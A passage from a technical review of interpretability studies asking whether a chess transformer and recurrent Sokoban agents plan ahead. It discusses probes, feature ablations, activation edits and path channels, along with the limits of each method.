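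Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used no future-move labels in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, and trained substitutes that reproduce the output of each attention layer and MLP from a small number of features. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. They interpreted features by looking at the positions that activated them most, then switched features off to see how they affected each other and the chosen move.

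In one puzzle, the solution was again a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by checkmate with the rook on h4. Features for rook attacks were active on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carried information from there to g6. Nobody trained these features to predict future moves, whereas a supervised probe might learn from its labels to work out the third move itself. The result is therefore useful independent support for look-ahead, though it comes from a single position. The human interpretation of the features could also be wrong, since a rook-attack feature might be active on h4 only because the rook could already move there.

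Lin and colleagues made a broader measurement that fits Cruz's results on alternative lines. They identified the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two leading moves in a position. On average, only 7 percent of the features that appeared in either set appeared in both. BT4 thus seems to process the two moves largely separately, which is compatible with looking ahead along each but is not evidence of it.

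In another position, BT4 gave a probability of only 28.8 percent to a queen move that was immediate checkmate, and 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. Switching off a feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised the checkmating move's probability to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to the model overvaluing defence, which resembles the late shift towards safety in forgotten puzzles. But when they altered later features in the proposed chain of causes, the moves' probabilities changed by only about two to four points, so those steps explain little of the 62-point rise. The substitutes also fail to reproduce up to 40 percent of the variance in some layers' outputs, so part of the explanation may be in what they miss.

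## Reading plans in Sokoban agents

The Sokoban levels researchers use are walled grids, usually with four boxes and four targets. A player who walks into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues probed a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it keeps an internal memory from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each run through all three is called a "tick". The agent learned from rewards for solving levels, without a built-in search procedure or an explicit model of the game. Yet it solves more levels when researchers make it stand still for a few steps before its first move. These "thinking steps" don't change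 the board, so the improvement suggests that the agent uses the time to plan.

Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for nearby squares, so a plan could be a map with an arrow on each square. Bush and colleagues give each square two labels of this kind. One is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, and the other is the direction of the next push of a box off it. Either label is "never" if that event doesn't happen again in the episode.

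They also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions. Probes that read a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the board. If the agent has a plan, it therefore more likely stores it as a map than as a list of actions.

### Probe scores and what they leave open

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, which gives each rare direction as much weight as "never". The table shows averages calculated from their scores for each label. Some probes read the activations for one square, and others read a 3×3 block.

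| Probe input | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3×3 | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Board only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square probes have only 160 weights, so they can't compute a route themselves. But the board-only baseline is weak, because its input covers at most nine squares, which is often too few to locate the nearest target. The activations for one square can contain information from the whole board, so part of the probes' advantage over the baseline may come from simple facts about distant boxes and targets. A program that draws the shortest route from each box to a target would be a better baseline.

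Even with a strong baseline, accurate predictions from a probe would not be enough to show planning, because the labels come from the agent's own later behaviour. Suppose an agent always pushes a box down when there is a target below it. Its activations might encode "down" on those squares, and a probe would then predict the pushes correctly. Editing the activations might even change the pushes. Both results could occur without the agent working out where the pushes lead.

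### Plans that change before the agent moves

If the agent plans, its plan should develop before it acts. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each tick. The decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent later did. In selected examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. A habit that takes several ticks to settle could still produce these results.

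Specially designed levels provide a stronger test. The agent starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto a target. That target is at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push that box out of the way instead.

To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps with a corridor of length 2, one step for length 6 (which the paper's text gives as 4), two for length 10 and three for length 14. A habit of pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target would not explain why longer corridors require more time. In five examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan was at first to push the box onto the nearby target. The decoded path then grew backward from the far end, and the planned push changed once the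 path reached the entrance.

Bush and colleagues also removed the agent from some levels. The probe still decoded routes from boxes to targets, so the routes don't depend on the agent having a move to make. In other levels, they changed the walls during play. The decoded plan changed in all five examples where a new wall blocked a route, but in only three of five where removing a wall opened a shorter one. The two failures suggest that the agent sometimes keeps a stored route instead of working out a new one from the current board.

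Over the first 50 million training steps, versions of the agent with more readable plans also tended to gain more from thinking steps. This is weak evidence of a link between the two, because training could improve both independently. Readable plans also don't guarantee a large benefit from extra thinking time. A DRC with one layer and nine ticks had readable plans, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

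### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues next tried to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. They used 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along either kind of route. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added an arrow to the first square of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

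| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe (%) | Agent's route, random vectors (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes' vectors did much better on average than random vectors of about the same length, though the random vectors' results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The agent also completed the long route although the edits added an arrow only to its first square. However, the edits made the short route less attractive at every step, which might have been enough to send an agent with simple habits along the long route.

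An experiment with 200 more blocked-corridor levels comes closer to testing look-ahead. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps. Bush and colleagues then added an arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor, a move it could make only later, and left the box's arrow unchanged. When they made this edit at layer 2, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Editing the box's arrow at the same layer worked no better than using random vectors.

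In this case, changing a planned move also changed the agent's present move so that the planned one became possible. The agent could have done this without simulating the whole solution, by following a learned rule against blocking squares on its planned path. Even with such a rule, the present push would depend on a plan, and not only on the nearby box and target as a habit would.

### Four probes on ordinary hard levels

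Bush and colleagues designed the levels for these edits. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited their own DRC agent on a standard set of hard levels. They used probes for box direction, agent direction, the next box the agent would push and the next target it would fill. Their agent-direction label for a square was the direction in which the agent would next leave it, not the direction in which it would step onto it.

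They measured the effect of the edits in two ways. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. For the best-case effect, they tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked. They added this measure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box. The last column of the table shows the best-case effect expected if the three tries were independent and each succeeded at the probe's average rate.

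| Probe | F1 (%) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) | Expected from three independent tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but edits made with it had less effect. Only edits made with the box-direction probe had a strong effect. The increase from 49.3 to 82.5 percent doesn't show that the agent avoids traps, since three tries would produce an even larger increase if the failures were random. A better test would compare edits that trap a box with edits that don't. If the agent resisted only the edits that trap a box, its response would depend on where the push leads.

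The weak effect for agent direction and Bush and colleagues' success rates of 90 percent or more come from very different tests. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route in levels where the agent could choose its path freely. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time, often when the agent was about to push a box and the plan for the box probably determined its move. They also suggest that some edits failed because the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. In one nearly empty level, the agent followed their edits for four steps, then switched to a shorter route when the edits stopped.

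### Walking in circles

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. They proposed that it circles to gain time for planning. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 was 51.1 percent at the start of a circle, compared with 68.1 percent at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. F1 then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points otherwise.

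The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because plans that start out worse have more room to improve. In both cases, F1 rose at each step by about 2 percent of the gap between its starting value and 100.

Other experiments support the explanation better. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. These results don't depend on the probe, and they suggest that most circles give the agent time to think.

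Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. Plans that improve with more time aren't enough to show that the agent does this. The researchers found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search explicitly. They also trained a ResNet, a network without memory between moves. A probe for box directions reached an F1 of 84.5 percent on the ResNet, but the network's plans didn't improve with more steps. A probe can therefore score high even when the network's plan doesn't develop over time.

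### Tracing the plan through the weights

The same group later looked for the plan without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of their DRC agent. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers mapped across the board. They identified 59 "path channels", which tend to be active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction.

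To test these labels, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier computation. The agent then solved 57.6 percent fewer levels, compared with 10.5 percent fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the number of levels solved by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

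They also compared edits to channels with the best-case results for probes from 2024.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7 |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7 |

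Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results support this for agent movement, but for box movement the gap is only 3.8 points, close to the margin of error. The channels with the highest scores hold just the next action, so a strong effect on the next move is not by itself evidence of planning.

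The weights provide evidence unavailable from the probes. Some connections extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Others make competing directions on the same square suppress each other until only the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. So the agent can hold two candidate routes at once, which the 2024 study had not found.

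Walls produce negative activations, which can spread back along a route and weaken it until another route takes over. To test this, the researchers took cases from 512 levels where part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation, and made that activation positive. This prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, and 48.9 percent of the time in channels for nearer moves. The positive activation may also have strengthened the bad route directly, so setting it to zero would have been a cleaner test. In one large level, the edit left the agent with a planned route through a wall.

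The network builds a route, meets an obstacle and abandons the route before acting on it, which is much harder to explain as a habit. The mechanism also led to a successful prediction. The original agent could solve a zigzag level only at sizes up to 15×15 squares, because the activations faded along longer routes. When the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, it solved versions up to 25×25.

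The agent chooses between routes by a cruder method than comparing their outcomes. When the researchers started it with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. It normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares lengths. This meets part of the 2024 definition of search, since routes compete, but the winning route need not have the best predicted outcome.

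Four other DRC agents had similar channels and route-extending connections. The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its route.

### When the decoded plan is incomplete or wrong

Bush and colleagues found that decoded plans often contained mistakes, especially in the agent's own path, even though the researchers had chosen examples in which at least one layer had a complete plan. They think most of these mistakes are stages in the agent's planning, because later steps usually corrected them. Some may instead be probe errors.

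Small error rates add up along a route, as they do across a board. The best one-square probe for box direction finds about 92 percent of the squares from which the agent will push a box. If its misses were independent, it would find all ten squares on a route of ten pushes only 43 percent of the time. A gap in the decoded route is therefore poor evidence that the agent's plan is incomplete.

The labels can also leave out part of a correct plan. They record only the next push from each square, but two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A probe that gives one arrow per square can't show both pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent stores the later push in a separate long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

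When a decoded plan differs from what the agent later does, the probe may be wrong, or the agent may have changed its plan. The low F1 at the start of a circle could therefore mean that the agent had no clear plan, or that it had a clear one and changed it.

The longest corridor levels show how to separate these cases. After the first thinking step, the decoded plan was to push the box onto the nearby target. The agent did this when it had no thinking steps, but not when it had five. Researchers could apply the same check more widely by copying the agent's state at a given tick, then making one copy act immediately while the other continues to think. If the decoded plan matches the first copy's move but not the second's, the probe probably decoded a plan that the agent later revised. The check works best for the next few moves, because the copy that acts immediately can also change its plan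 as it goes.
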